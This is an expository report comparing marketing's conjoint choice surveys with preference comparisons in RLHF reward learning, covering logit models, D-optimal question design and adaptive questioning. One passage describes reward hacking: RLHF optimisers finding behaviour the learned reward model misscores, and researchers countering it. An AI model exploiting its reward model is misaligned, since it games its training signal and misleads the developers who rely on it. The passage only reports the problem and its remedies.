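# Marketing findings on choice questions and their rediscovery in AI reward learning

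## Learning preferences from choices in marketing and in AI

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods that market researchers use to measure how much each feature of a product matters to buyers. Respondents rate, rank or choose between whole products designed by the researcher, rather than scoring features one at a time, and the researcher uses those judgements to estimate a number for each feature. Researchers use this indirect method because, according to Orme's *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* (2019), people cannot reliably express how they weigh separate features, though they can judge a product that has them.

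Researchers in robotics and AI now collect the same kind of answers to train AI systems. They show a person two behaviours of a robot, or two texts from a language model, and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to many such answers. This is a function that tends to give higher scores to the behaviour people preferred, and the AI system is then trained to score well on it. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The case for comparisons is much the same as in marketing. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) argue in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people cannot reliably assign a number to a robot's action. People often cannot demonstrate the right action either, because a robot with many joints is hard to operate.

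### A laptop, a car and a summary

Would you prefer a $1,000 laptop that weighs 7 pounds or a $2,000 laptop that weighs 3? This question comes from *History of ACA* (Johnson, 2001), the recollections of a market researcher who founded the survey-software company Sautooth Software. Price and weight are attributes, and $1,000 and $2,000 are levels of price. One answer shows only whether this person would pay $1,000 more for a laptop that is four pounds lighter. By asking a series of such questions with other prices and weights, the researcher can estimate the partworth of each level, which is the utility it adds.

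Suppose that the low price adds 2 units of utility over the high price, and the low weight adds 1 unit over the high weight. The cheap, heavy laptop then has a utility of 2, and the expensive, light one has a utility of 1. The manufacturer can also score laptops that were not in the survey, such as a cheap, light one, which would get 3.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trajectories for a robot, in this case a simulated car. The features of a trajectory correspond to the attributes of the laptop. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a similar study, used seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. Someone who dislikes tailgating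 will keep choosing the trajectory that stays farther from other cars, and the estimated weight on that distance goes up. A planner can then look for trajectories that score well under that person's weights.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They showed hired labelers two summaries of a post and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to 64,832 of these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser whose output the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references. The researchers did not give the reward model a list of features of a good summary to weigh.

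### The model that both fields use

Describe an option x by a list of features φ(x), and give each feature a weight. The utility of the option is the weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … = w · φ(x)

In conjoint analysis each φ is usually 1 if the option has a given attribute level and 0 if it does not, so the weights are the partworths. People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, and the logit choice model turns the utility difference into a probability:

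P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)]))

When the difference in utility is 0, the probability is 0.50. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The laptop buyer above, who gets a utility of 2 from the cheap, heavy machine and 1 from the other, should therefore choose the cheap one about 73 times in 100.

Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by exp(U(A)) gives exp(U(A)) / [exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))]. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from which modern RLHF descends, used the two-option form. Its U was the sum of predicted rewards over a video clip one or two seconds long. The paper compared U to the Elo ratings of chess players,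 where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

Stiennon and colleagues fitted their reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each labeler's choice. If the labeler picks the summary that the model scores 2 points higher, the model's probability for that choice is 0.88 and the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If the labeler picks the other summary, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Marketing statisticians would recognise this as fitting a logit model by maximum likelihood.

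Only differences in utility count in the formula, so a question cannot measure preferences for an attribute on which its options agree. For example, a choice between two 3-pound laptops gives no information about how much a person cares about a laptop's weight. The zero point is also arbitrary, which is why Stiennon and colleagues could shift their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The scale of the model's weights does matter. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the options unchanged but raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.88. Larger weights therefore describe a person who answers more consistently, with less response error (the part of the answers that the utilities do not explain). This consistency cannot be inferred from the ranking alone. Bıyık and Sadigh restrict the scale by assumption, capping the length of the weight vector at 1.

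Researchers in neither field believe that the model is literally true. Orme calls some assumptions of traditional conjoint analysis heroic, including the assumption that a product's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Johnson (2011), the founder of Sawtooth, goes further in *History of Sawtooth Software's CBC Program*. He reports that in a typical data set, the presence or absence of three or fewer attribute levels could account for the answers of 80% of respondents. That looks more like searching for must-haves than adding up partworths. Respondents also took only ten to fifteen seconds per choice, which is hardly enough time to weigh everything on the screen.

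Machine learning researchers have repaired the model in other ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes no matter how large the difference is. That lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and caps every predicted probability at 0.95. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports a deeper problem with clips of behaviour. When two clips collect equal reward, the standard model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A model based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available, fitted people's choices better.

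### Matching the vocabularies

The two fields use different words for nearly every part of this model, so a search using one field's terms will mostly miss the other's work. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, equate "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning. The other terms correspond about as directly.

| Marketing | Machine learning | Meaning |
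|---|---|---|
| Utility | Reward | The score of an option |
| Attribute level | Feature value | A property of an option |
| Partworth | Reward weight | How much that property adds to the score |
| Respondent | Annotator, labeler, user | The person who answers |
| Choice set, choice task | Query, comparison | The options in one question |
| Response error | Label noise | The part of an answer that utility does not explain |
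| Adaptive conjoint | Active learning | Choosing the next question in light of earlier answers |

### What limits the transfer

The resemblance is closest in robotics. Conjoint studies keep their attribute lists short. The survey platform in *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, on the ground that respondents tire quickly beyond that. Seven driving features is a similarly short list. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) says that reward learning for robots typically uses hand-coded features, and adds a feature that a neural network learns from the comparisons. This improved predictions, which suggests that the hand-coded list had left out something people cared about.

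With language models, the designer no longer lists the features. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues is a large neural network whose last step is linear, so its score is still a weighted sum of features. But the network learns the features along with the weights, and there are far more of them than there are attributes in any survey. The designer also has less control over the options. A market researcher can offer a choice between a 3-pound laptop and a 7-pound one that is otherwise identical, but nobody can produce two summaries that differ only in accuracy with the same precision. The pairs usually come from whatever the models happen to write. Marketing results that depend on building options attribute by attribute should therefore carry over to robots more easily than to language models.

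Marketing and AI also often treat differences between respondents differently. Marketers want to know how buyers differ, since a minority with unusual tastes may be a market. Stiennon and colleagues wanted one standard of quality, so they trained their labelers to judge as the researchers would. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Such projects treat disagreement as error to be reduced. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications pool individuals in one model. But early choice-based conjoint studies also pooled their respondents because, as Johnson recalls, researchers could seldom ask one person enough questions to estimate that person's partworths. And some AI systems, such as a robot that serves one owner, need to learn an individual's preferences.

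The largest difference between the two fields may be how they use the answers. A market researcher feeds the partworths into a simulator that predicts what share of respondents would pick each product, and a somewhat wrong partworth makes the forecast somewhat wrong. In RLHF, an optimiser searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and it tends to find behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the reward as the summariser drifted from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the system trained, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. An RLHF study needs a reward model that is accurate on behaviour the system does not yet produce when the questions begin.

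Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the comparisons should come from the current family of models. Developers often buy them from outside vendors. A contract of about $500,000, which he treats as small, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. That schedule leaves room to adapt between batches, but little room to choose each question based on the last answer.

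### Two histories

Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory behind conjoint analysis in mathematical psychology in 1964, and Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the method to marketing in 1971. Johnson ran a similar study in 1970, for a client whose product had 28 features, without knowing of either line of work, so marketing has its own precedent for independent rediscovery. In the mid-1970s his colleague Frank Goode wrote a program that selected informative pairwise questions for a survey on recruiting incentives for a branch of the US military. By the end of the decade Johnson had an interview running on an Apple II that updated the partworths after every answer and chose the next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about them. Sawtooth released it in 1985 as Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, or ACA. Choice-based conjoint developed from the econometrician Daniel McFadden's work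 of the early 1970s and spread after Sawtooth released software for it in 1993. Hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's weights together with the distribution of weights in the population, then made it possible to estimate an individual's weights from a few choices. Johnson estimates that choice-based conjoint overtook ACA in about 2000, and Brauner still describes it as the standard.

The machine-learning research is much more recent. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings, most of it from 2011 onwards. Their own paper, published in June 2017, showed that the approach could scale. In simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers from a person were enough for training, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The next month, Sadigh and colleagues presented their driving study, in which the system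 chose questions to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible. Johnson had used an Apple II to choose questions that narrowed down weights about four decades earlier. The summarisation work followed in 2020, and comparisons became a routine part of training language models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, the industry relies on professional workforces and proprietary data, and AI systems supply some of the feedback that people used to give.

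### Judging a lesson, and the order of decisions

This report calls a marketing finding *inherited* if marketing and reward learning both took it from a common source. The logit model is a clear example. Christiano and colleagues credit Bradley and Terry and the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, while marketing got the model through McFadden, who built on Luce. A finding is *reinvented* if the later field reached it without citing the earlier one. We judge this by citation because nobody can check what a researcher heard at a seminar, and the word implies no fault. A finding is *partly learned* if it reached reward learning without the conditions or remedies that marketing attached to it, or if robotics took it up and language-model work did not. A finding is *missed* if reward learning has no counterpart to it even though the circumstances that make it true are present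 there too. A rule about six attributes, for example, may not apply to a neural network, in which case reward learning has not missed it.

Preference questions can ask only which option a person prefers, or also how strongly. In his computer interviews, Johnson at first recorded only which of two options a respondent preferred. He later used a scale from "strongly prefer left" to "strongly prefer right" because he found that the strength of a preference added information. Developers of language models often collect such graded answers too, but according to Lambert they commonly reduce them to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. This may be reasonable, since marketing also moved to plain choices, which Orme considers more realistic for respondents and easier to defend statistically, although each choice yields less information.

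With plain choices as the format, these decisions remain, roughly in the order in which a designer meets them:

1. Which comparisons to ask, given that the information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers can pin down the weights, itself depends on those unknown weights.
2. Whether to fix the questions in advance or let earlier answers pick the next one.
3. How close in utility the two options should be, since a near-tie is also a hard question.
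4. What to do about mistakes in early answers, if those answers shape the later questions.
5. Whether to fit one set of weights for everybody, one for each person, or something in between.
6. How to find out whether all this effort beat a simpler questionnaire.

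## Choosing comparisons when the best design depends on the unknown preferences

Suppose a laptop maker can pay for a fixed number of answers and wants to estimate buyers' partworths as precisely as possible. With two prices and two weights, it can ask four kinds of question. It can ask buyers to choose between a cheap, heavy laptop and an expensive, light one, or between a laptop and another that is both cheaper and lighter. It can also ask them to choose between laptops that differ only in price, or only in weight. The best mix depends on how much buyers care about price and weight, which is what the maker is running the survey to find out.

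### What one answer is worth

Let z be the feature difference φ(A) − φ(B). The utility gap between the options is then u = w · z, and the logit model turns it into p, the probability of choosing A. Let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one answer is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its first derivative with respect to the weights is (y − p)z, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Here zzᵀ, the outer product, is a square table that holds the product of every two entries of z. The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from the best fit, and a sharp fall means a precise estimate. Adding it up over all the questions and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information matrix:

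I(w) = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

In a large sample, the inverse of this matrix is roughly the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The formula does not include the answers, so a designer who has a guess at the weights can work out how precise a survey will be before anyone takes it. The guess is needed because p depends on w. Rose and Bliemer (2005) use this fact about the formula in *Sample optimality in the design of stated choice experiments*, a working paper from transport research.

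Linear regression does not have this problem. If people stated how much they preferred A as a number, equal to w · z plus random error with variance s², the matrix would be Σ zzᵀ / s². It does not contain the weights, so the same questions are best whatever people want. The statistics package SAS therefore has a design macro for choice surveys that requires the user to enter assumed weights, and another for linear models that does not.

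The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, at 0.25. It falls to 0.197 for a gap of 1, 0.105 for a gap of 2, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, people choose the better option 98% of the time, so each answer provides about a fourteenth as much information as it would for a tie with the same feature difference.

### The best questions for a laptop survey

To compare surveys, a designer has to reduce the matrix to one number, usually its determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller volume for the confidence region around the estimated weights, and the design with the largest determinant is called D-optimal. Rose and Bliemer describe an older alternative, which adds up the variances of the weights and ignores their covariances. They also warn that a design can have a good determinant and still leave some individual weights poorly measured.

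Moving from the worse level of an attribute to the better one counts as 1, so z is (1, −1) for the trade-off question, (1, 1) for the better-on-both question, and (0, 1) for the weight-only question. The table gives the determinant for two small surveys, each with two questions of different kinds, under three assumptions about what buyers want.

| Survey | Partworths 0 and 0 | Partworths 2 and 1 | Partworths 4 and 2 |
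|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off and better-on-both | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Trade-off and weight-only | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.011 |

If buyers are indifferent, the first survey is much better. With two weights, doubling the number of answers multiplies the determinant by four, so the second survey would need twice as many answers to match the first. With the earlier partworths of 2 and 1, the second survey is slightly better. If both partworths double, the first survey needs more than three times as many answers as the second, because almost every buyer picks the laptop that is better on both attributes and the maker learns almost nothing from their answers.

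Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one assumed value of the weights. Pairing these four questions gives six possible two-question surveys. Among these six, the first survey in the table is locally optimal for indifferent buyers, and the second for buyers with partworths of 2 and 1.

### Designing with a guess

For a long time, designers of choice surveys assumed that every weight was zero. Under this assumption, respondents are equally likely to choose either option, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every question. Because this constant does not affect which design is best, designers could use designs from linear regression. But the assumption conflicts with the reason for running a survey, which is that researchers expect some weights to differ from zero.

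Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed how much efficiency this habit loses in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*. They assumed reasonable non-zero weights instead, and included the choice probabilities when measuring efficiency. For a question with several options, this means subtracting the probability-weighted average of the options' features from each option's features, then weighting each option by its probability. With two options, the calculation reduces to the p(1 − p) formula above.

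They improved designs by swapping and relabelling. Swapping exchanges the levels of an attribute between the options in one question. If a question offers a cheap, light laptop against an expensive, heavy one, the utility gap is 3. Swapping the weights makes it a choice between a cheap, heavy laptop and an expensive, light one, and the gap falls to 1. Relabelling exchanges the levels of an attribute throughout the survey, so that every 3-pound laptop becomes a 7-pound one and vice versa. Both methods can bring the options closer in utility, which raises p(1 − p).

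Conventional designs vary the attributes independently of one another, show each level equally often, and let the options in a question share as few levels as possible. A swap that brings the options closer in utility can weaken any of these properties. Huber and Zwerina's measure shows whether the gain in p(1 − p) outweighs the loss.

They tried the process on five designs, and it reduced the number of respondents needed for a given error by 10–50%. The gains were smaller, though still substantial, when the assumed weights were badly wrong. But there cannot be a gain for every wrong guess. In the laptop example, a maker who designs for partworths of 2 and 1 will need twice as many answers as a conventional designer if buyers are in fact indifferent. *D-efficient or deficient?*, a study of choices between modes of transport, adds that earlier work on wrong guesses assumed surveys with few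 distinct questions, often under 20. Computer surveys can easily have many more.

### Where the guess comes from

One remedy is a pilot study, in which the researcher surveys a small group, estimates the weights from their answers, and designs the main survey around those estimates. Toubia, Hauser and Simester call this use of other respondents' answers aggregate customization. A pilot suits surveys in which many people answer a few questions each. It would be small next to the typical survey size that Rose and Bliemer give, which is 200 respondents with eight choices each.

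The pilot also needs a design. In *Efficiency measure and utility balance*, a thread on a forum for users of survey-design software, a specialist advises against assuming zero weights even for the pilot. Researchers usually know something about preferences, such as that people dislike higher prices. Efficient designs help most in small samples, and the pilot has the smallest sample in the project, so it makes little sense to ignore that knowledge.

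The other remedy is to account for uncertainty in the guess. Sándor and Wedel (2001), in *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs*, asked managers what they expected the weights to be and how sure they were. They converted the answers into a probability distribution over the weights and looked for the design that did best on average over that distribution. This takes more computation because it requires calculating the determinant for many possible values of the weights. An earlier algorithm by Zwerina and colleagues used a single guess and, as *Comparing algorithms and criteria for designing Bayesian conjoint choice experiments* notes, did not account for uncertainty about it.

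Averaging over possible partworths can change which questions to ask. Suppose the laptop maker thinks partworths of (0, 0) and (2, 1) are equally likely. The trade-off and better-on-both survey then has the higher average log-determinant, because it is far better in the first case and only slightly worse in the second. If the maker instead thinks (2, 1) and (4, 2) are equally likely, the other survey is the better choice.

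In Sándor and Wedel's application, the design based on managers' beliefs gave standard errors 30–50% lower, an improvement that would otherwise require two to four times as many respondents. Ferrini and Scarpa compared four designs in simulations based on a real survey about rural landscapes, first with a correct model of the choices and then with an incorrect one. D-optimal designs looked promising, especially those that averaged over an informative prior. Such a prior requires some knowledge of buyers' preferences. Managers who have sold laptops for years probably know roughly how much buyers will pay for a lighter one, but a team with a new kind of product may have nobody to ask.

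### How far apart the options should be

Huber and Zwerina brought options closer together, but it does not follow that the best question is a tie. A worked example shows why.

Suppose there are k weights to estimate. All but one of the attributes have two levels and vary independently, as in a conventional design. The last attribute, say price, can take any value. The designer uses it to set the utility gap between the options to u in every question. The gap favours one option in some questions and the other in the rest, so that its direction is unrelated to the two-level attributes.

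Because the utility gap is a linear function of the price difference and the other attributes, the designer can replace price with the gap in the calculation. This multiplies the determinant by a constant. The average of zzᵀ is now a diagonal table, with a fixed entry for each two-level attribute and u² for the gap. Every question has the same p(1 − p), so

det I(w) ∝ [p(1 − p)]ᵏ u²

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to u. The first factor contributes −k tanh(u/2) and the second contributes 2/u. Setting the sum to zero gives the D-optimal gap:

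u tanh(u/2) = 2/k

| Weights to estimate (k) | Best utility gap (u) | Expected split of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92/8 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82/18 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74/26 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67/33 |

The factor u² favours wide gaps. If every question were an exact tie, u would be 0 and so would the determinant. The answers would show how people trade off the attributes, but not how strongly they care about any of them. The factor p(1 − p) favours narrow gaps, and it is multiplied into the determinant once for each weight, so the best gap narrows as the number of weights grows.

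With two weights, a designer who sets every gap at 0.5 needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who sets every gap at 1.54, the best value. Setting every gap at 3 requires about 1.65 times as many. The best gap depends on the unknown weights, so the designer still has to guess them.

Kanninen (2002) derived D-optimal designs of the same form in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*. They resemble conventional designs except that one attribute is used to set the choice probabilities. According to the specialist in the forum thread, her optimum for two options was a split of about 72/28, which the formula above gives for five weights. The specialist adds that the optimum changes with the number of options, and that Kanninen later found it also varied with the number of questions. In the 1990s, transport researchers had derived a split of 91.7/8.3, which the formula gives for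 one weight.

For large k, the best gap is close to 2/√k. For a reward model with 4,000 features in its last layer, the best gap would be about 0.03, which corresponds to a 51/49 split in choices. Taking this literally for language models would be unwise, because designers have little control over the text and the formula ignores the extra mistakes people may make when options are so close.

### How RLHF researchers dropped the weights

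Machine-learning theorists have a simple way of avoiding the guess. They assume that no reward gap exceeds some limit B, and replace p(1 − p) by its value at that limit. Call this value c. It is the smallest that p(1 − p) can be, so the true information matrix is at least

c Σ zzᵀ

The designer then picks the pairs that make Σ zzᵀ large. This sum doesn't depend on the unknown weights, and any guarantee about the result holds for all weights within the limit. The designer can also choose a whole batch of comparisons before anyone labels them, which suits developers who buy labels from outside vendors.

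However, c is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pairs are best. A D-optimal design for the worst case is therefore the same as a D-optimal design for weights of zero, the kind of design that Huber and Zwerina set out to improve in 1996.

Dropping p(1 − p) does little harm if all the reward gaps are small, because p(1 − p) then hardly varies. It does more harm when the gaps are large. In the worked example, it leaves a determinant proportional to u², which favors the widest gap available, although a designer with many weights should want a small one. With eight weights and gaps of up to 4, a designer who follows the simplified rule will choose gaps of 4 instead of 0.72 and will need about eight times as many labels for the same precision. Pools of real text are less extreme, because a large feature difference need not mean a large reward gap. But the two will often occur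 together, as when one response is fluent and helpful and the other is gibberish.

The guarantee also weakens as the largest possible gap grows. The constant c is 0.105 if gaps can reach 2, but 0.0025 if they can reach 6. With gaps as large as 6, the theory allows for labels that are a hundredth as informative as labels on ties.

Zhao and Jun (2026) review this work in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, tracing experimental design back to the statisticians Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1960. They list several recent RLHF methods that use D-optimality or its relative G-optimality, which minimises the largest prediction variance over all pairs. These include two 2025 methods, one by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues that combines D-optimal design with randomised exploration, and one by Kveton and colleagues that applies D-optimal design to language models. Zhao and Jun object that the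 methods they list have worst-case guarantees and do not adapt to the problem at hand. A worst-case guarantee does not show whether a method uses p(1 − p), since a researcher can use estimated probabilities to pick pairs and still bound the error by its worst case.

### Choosing pairs for the model that comes out

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) ask a more practical question in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* A developer can generate extra responses cheaply, but human labels are expensive. The developer could therefore generate many responses to each prompt and label only the most useful pairs, instead of generating two and labelling that pair. A pair's usefulness depends on how much labelling it improves the language model, because the developer wants precise reward weights only as a means to a good model.

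They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Each response has an implied reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model from which training began. DPO adjusts the trained model until these implied rewards fit people's choices under the usual logit formula.

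Their criterion combines two matrices. Σ_D is the average of zzᵀ over the pairs that the developer labels. In the linear case its z is the feature difference, up to a constant. The other matrix, which they write as I(θ), is the Fisher information of the language model itself. In the linear case, it measures how much the features vary among the responses that the model writes. The developer should choose pairs to minimise

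tr( I(θ) Σ_D⁻¹ )

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This adds up the errors in the estimated weights, counting an error more heavily if it concerns features that vary a lot in the model's output. If every response the model writes is polite, a poor estimate of the value of politeness does little harm, and the developer can spend the labels elsewhere.

Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the trained model's performance is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove that no method can achieve a shortfall below another constant times the same quantity, on average over a prior for the true parameters. The criterion is therefore right up to constants, but the constants hide how the best design depends on the unknown preferences. Σ_D leaves out p(1 − p), which Han and colleagues absorb into the constants by assuming bounded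 scores. If reward gaps can reach 4, that step alone can separate the upper and lower bounds by a factor of 14 or more.

I(θ) still depends on the unknown preferences, because the right θ describes the model at the end of training. Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Graßhoff and Schwabe's (2008) work on locally optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model, which shows that the best comparisons can depend strongly on the unknown utilities. They use the reference model as a guess for the final model. Training penalises the model for moving far from the reference, so the guess should not be far off, and they prove that the loss from using it is bounded by a factor that depends on the distance between the two models.

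This is a locally optimal design in the sense of Huber and Zwerina, with the reference model as the prior. But that prior contains no information about human preferences. At the reference model, the trained and reference probabilities are equal, so every implied reward is zero and every p is one half. Putting p(1 − p) back into Σ_D there would not change the design. A developer with no preference data may have no better guess, and Han and colleagues consider only this first round of labelling.

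They tested the criterion in four settings. In a simulation with a separate parameter for each response, the design based on the reference model did almost as well as one based on the true rewards, and both clearly beat picking pairs at random. Picking the responses that the reference model was most likely to write did badly. But the true rewards in this simulation were close together, which is when ignoring p(1 − p) does the least harm. A second simulation, with linear features, gave much the same ranking.

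They then fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. In one test they chose 175 prompts out of 1,000, with two responses each. In another they took 175 prompts with eight responses each, and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The chosen pairs gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model than arbitrary pairs did.

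The last test used Pythia-2.8B, another small model, and 160,800 existing comparisons of chatbot responses. GPT-4.1 judged each model's responses against the ones people had preferred in the original data. With 50% or 60% of the data (80,400 or 96,480 pairs), models trained on the selected comparisons won more often than models trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. Because the language-model tests compared the criterion only with arbitrary selection, they do not show how it would perform against one that took account of p(1 − p).

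### Keeping the dependence

Zhao and Jun do keep p(1 − p) in the matrix. They also change the goal. They want the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair, so what matters is the sign of each reward gap. For each pair, they divide the standard error of the estimated gap by the size of the true gap, and they choose the design that makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible:

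minimise the maximum over pairs of √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z) / |w · z|, where H is the average of p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Zhao and Jun explain the idea with two pairs. The first pair's estimated gap has a wide confidence interval that lies entirely above zero, so its winner is already clear. The second pair's interval is narrower but includes zero. A designer who wants to reduce uncertainty in general would ask about the first pair, but Zhao and Jun would ask about the second because its winner is still uncertain.

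This criterion depends on the true weights through both p and the gap, so Zhao and Jun treat the exact version as an ideal and approximate it with estimates they update as labels arrive. They prove that the main term in the number of labels needed is close to the theoretical minimum, up to a constant that depends on the largest reward gap. They also offer a simpler method that picks pairs greedily, and report that both methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

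Rose and Bliemer proposed something very similar for transport surveys in 2005. The determinant can improve while some weights remain imprecise, so they divided each weight by its standard error to find the sample size at which it would become statistically significant. They then looked for the design that made all the weights significant with the fewest respondents. Both methods compare a quantity's error with its size and focus on the worst case. In their related-work section, Zhao and Jun discuss bandit algorithms and RLHF but don't mention choice surveys in transport or marketing.

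It is debatable whether every pair deserves this attention. If a designer asked about one pair in isolation, establishing the winner at the usual 95% level would take about 20 answers when the gap is 1 and about 1,500 when it is 0.1. Shared features reduce these numbers, since answers about one pair also provide information about others, but close pairs still need the most labels. Choosing the wrong winner also does the least harm in these pairs. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than find the best response, because correctly ranking the first of three responses but confusing the other two still misses something that matters for training. This is a fair point when the second and third responses differ noticeably, but it is less persuasive when they are nearly equal. Han and colleagues' approach of weighting errors by their effect on the trained model seems closer to what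 a developer needs.

A method could combine Han and colleagues' weighting by effect on the trained model with Zhao and Jun's p(1 − p). An ordinary labelling contract is enough to do this. If labels arrive weekly, the first delivery can serve as the pilot study. The developer fits a reward model to it, uses the predicted gaps to estimate p(1 − p) for the remaining pairs, and chooses the next batch accordingly. Fitting several reward models and averaging over them would be a rough version of Sándor and Wedel's remedy.

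The lesson is *partly learned*. Both fields took the D-optimal criterion from statistics. Worst-case RLHF designs use it in the form that suits linear regression, without the choice probabilities and the two remedies that marketing researchers had added by 2001. Zhao and Jun have restored the probabilities, and Han and colleagues are aware of the problem from the statistical literature. Robotics researchers have learned more of the lesson. In their driving study, Sadigh and colleagues chose each question by considering all the weights that were still plausible, which is close in spirit to averaging over a prior.

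## Using earlier answers to pick the next question

In a pilot study, researchers guess one person's preferences from other people's answers. A computer running the survey can also use the person's own earlier answers to pick the next question. Johnson's interviews did this in the 1980s, mostly with graded answers. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) showed how to do it with plain choices. Thirteen years later, robotics researchers published a closely related method called volume removal.

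### A buyer with two unknown weights

Suppose a laptop maker wants to know how much one buyer would pay for a lighter machine and for longer battery life. Utility is measured in money, with one unit worth $200. The maker knows only that the buyer would pay between $0 and $800 for the lighter machine and between $0 and $400 for the battery. On a graph with the first amount on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the possible pairs of amounts fill a rectangle twice as wide as it is high.

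Each choice question divides the rectangle with a straight line. For example, a question might offer a light laptop and an otherwise identical heavy one that costs $400 less. Buyers to the right of the $400 line prefer the light laptop, and those to the left prefer the heavy one. If people never made mistakes, one answer would rule out everybody on the other side of the line.

Toubia and colleagues want a question to meet four criteria. Neither option should be better on every attribute, both answers should be possible in light of earlier ones, and both should be about equally likely. The set that remains should also be compact, not long and thin. The third criterion comes from a short calculation. If every point in the set is equally likely and the line splits it into shares π₁ and π₂, the share expected to remain after the answer is

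π₁² + π₂²

This is 0.5 for an even split and 0.625 for a split of one quarter to three quarters.

The fourth criterion distinguishes between questions that all split the set evenly. Asking whether the buyer would pay $200 for the longer battery also halves the rectangle, but it leaves a strip $800 wide and $200 high, while the $400 question leaves a square. If the maker then guesses the middle of what is left, the average squared error is more than twice as large for the strip as for the square.

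The method picks each question in three steps:

1. Find the centre of the set and its longest axis. The centre is the point whose distances to the sides have the largest product, which in the rectangle is the middle ($400 and $200). With many attributes, finding the longest line inside the set would take too long, so the program fits an ellipsoid around the centre and uses the longest axis of that.
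2. Follow the axis to the edge of the set in both directions. This gives two imaginary buyers. Both would pay $200 for the battery, but one would pay nothing for a lighter laptop and the other would pay $800.
3. Design the best product for each imaginary buyer on a fixed budget, where each feature costs what it is worth to the buyer at the centre. The $800 buyer gets a light laptop, and the other can get a heavy one that is $400 cheaper. The buyer at the centre is indifferent between the two, so the line passes through the centre.

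If the real buyer picks the light laptop, the square on the right remains. The next question can be about paying $200 for the battery. If the buyer says yes, the following question can be about paying $600 for the lighter machine. Three answers leave an eighth of the rectangle. With four products in a question, the method uses the two longest axes, and each answer leaves about a quarter of the set. Real attributes often have only a few levels, so the cuts pass near the centre rather than exactly through it.

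Toubia and colleagues tried the method on 354 people who might apply to an executive education programme. Each person answered 12 questions, choosing from four programmes each time. If the questions split the set evenly, estimates from the first few answers should predict the later answers no better than chance, which is almost exactly what happened. The final estimates fitted all 12 answers perfectly, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the method only uses questions for which every answer is compatible with the previous ones.

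### When the buyer makes a mistake

Suppose the buyer would really pay $300 extra for a lighter laptop. If the lighter one costs $400 more, the utility gap is half a unit in favour of the heavier one, and the logit model gives a 38% chance that the buyer picks the lighter one anyway. If that happens, the method permanently rules out every value below $400, including the true one. Later answers will move the estimate down towards $400 but no lower, and none of them can reveal the mistake.

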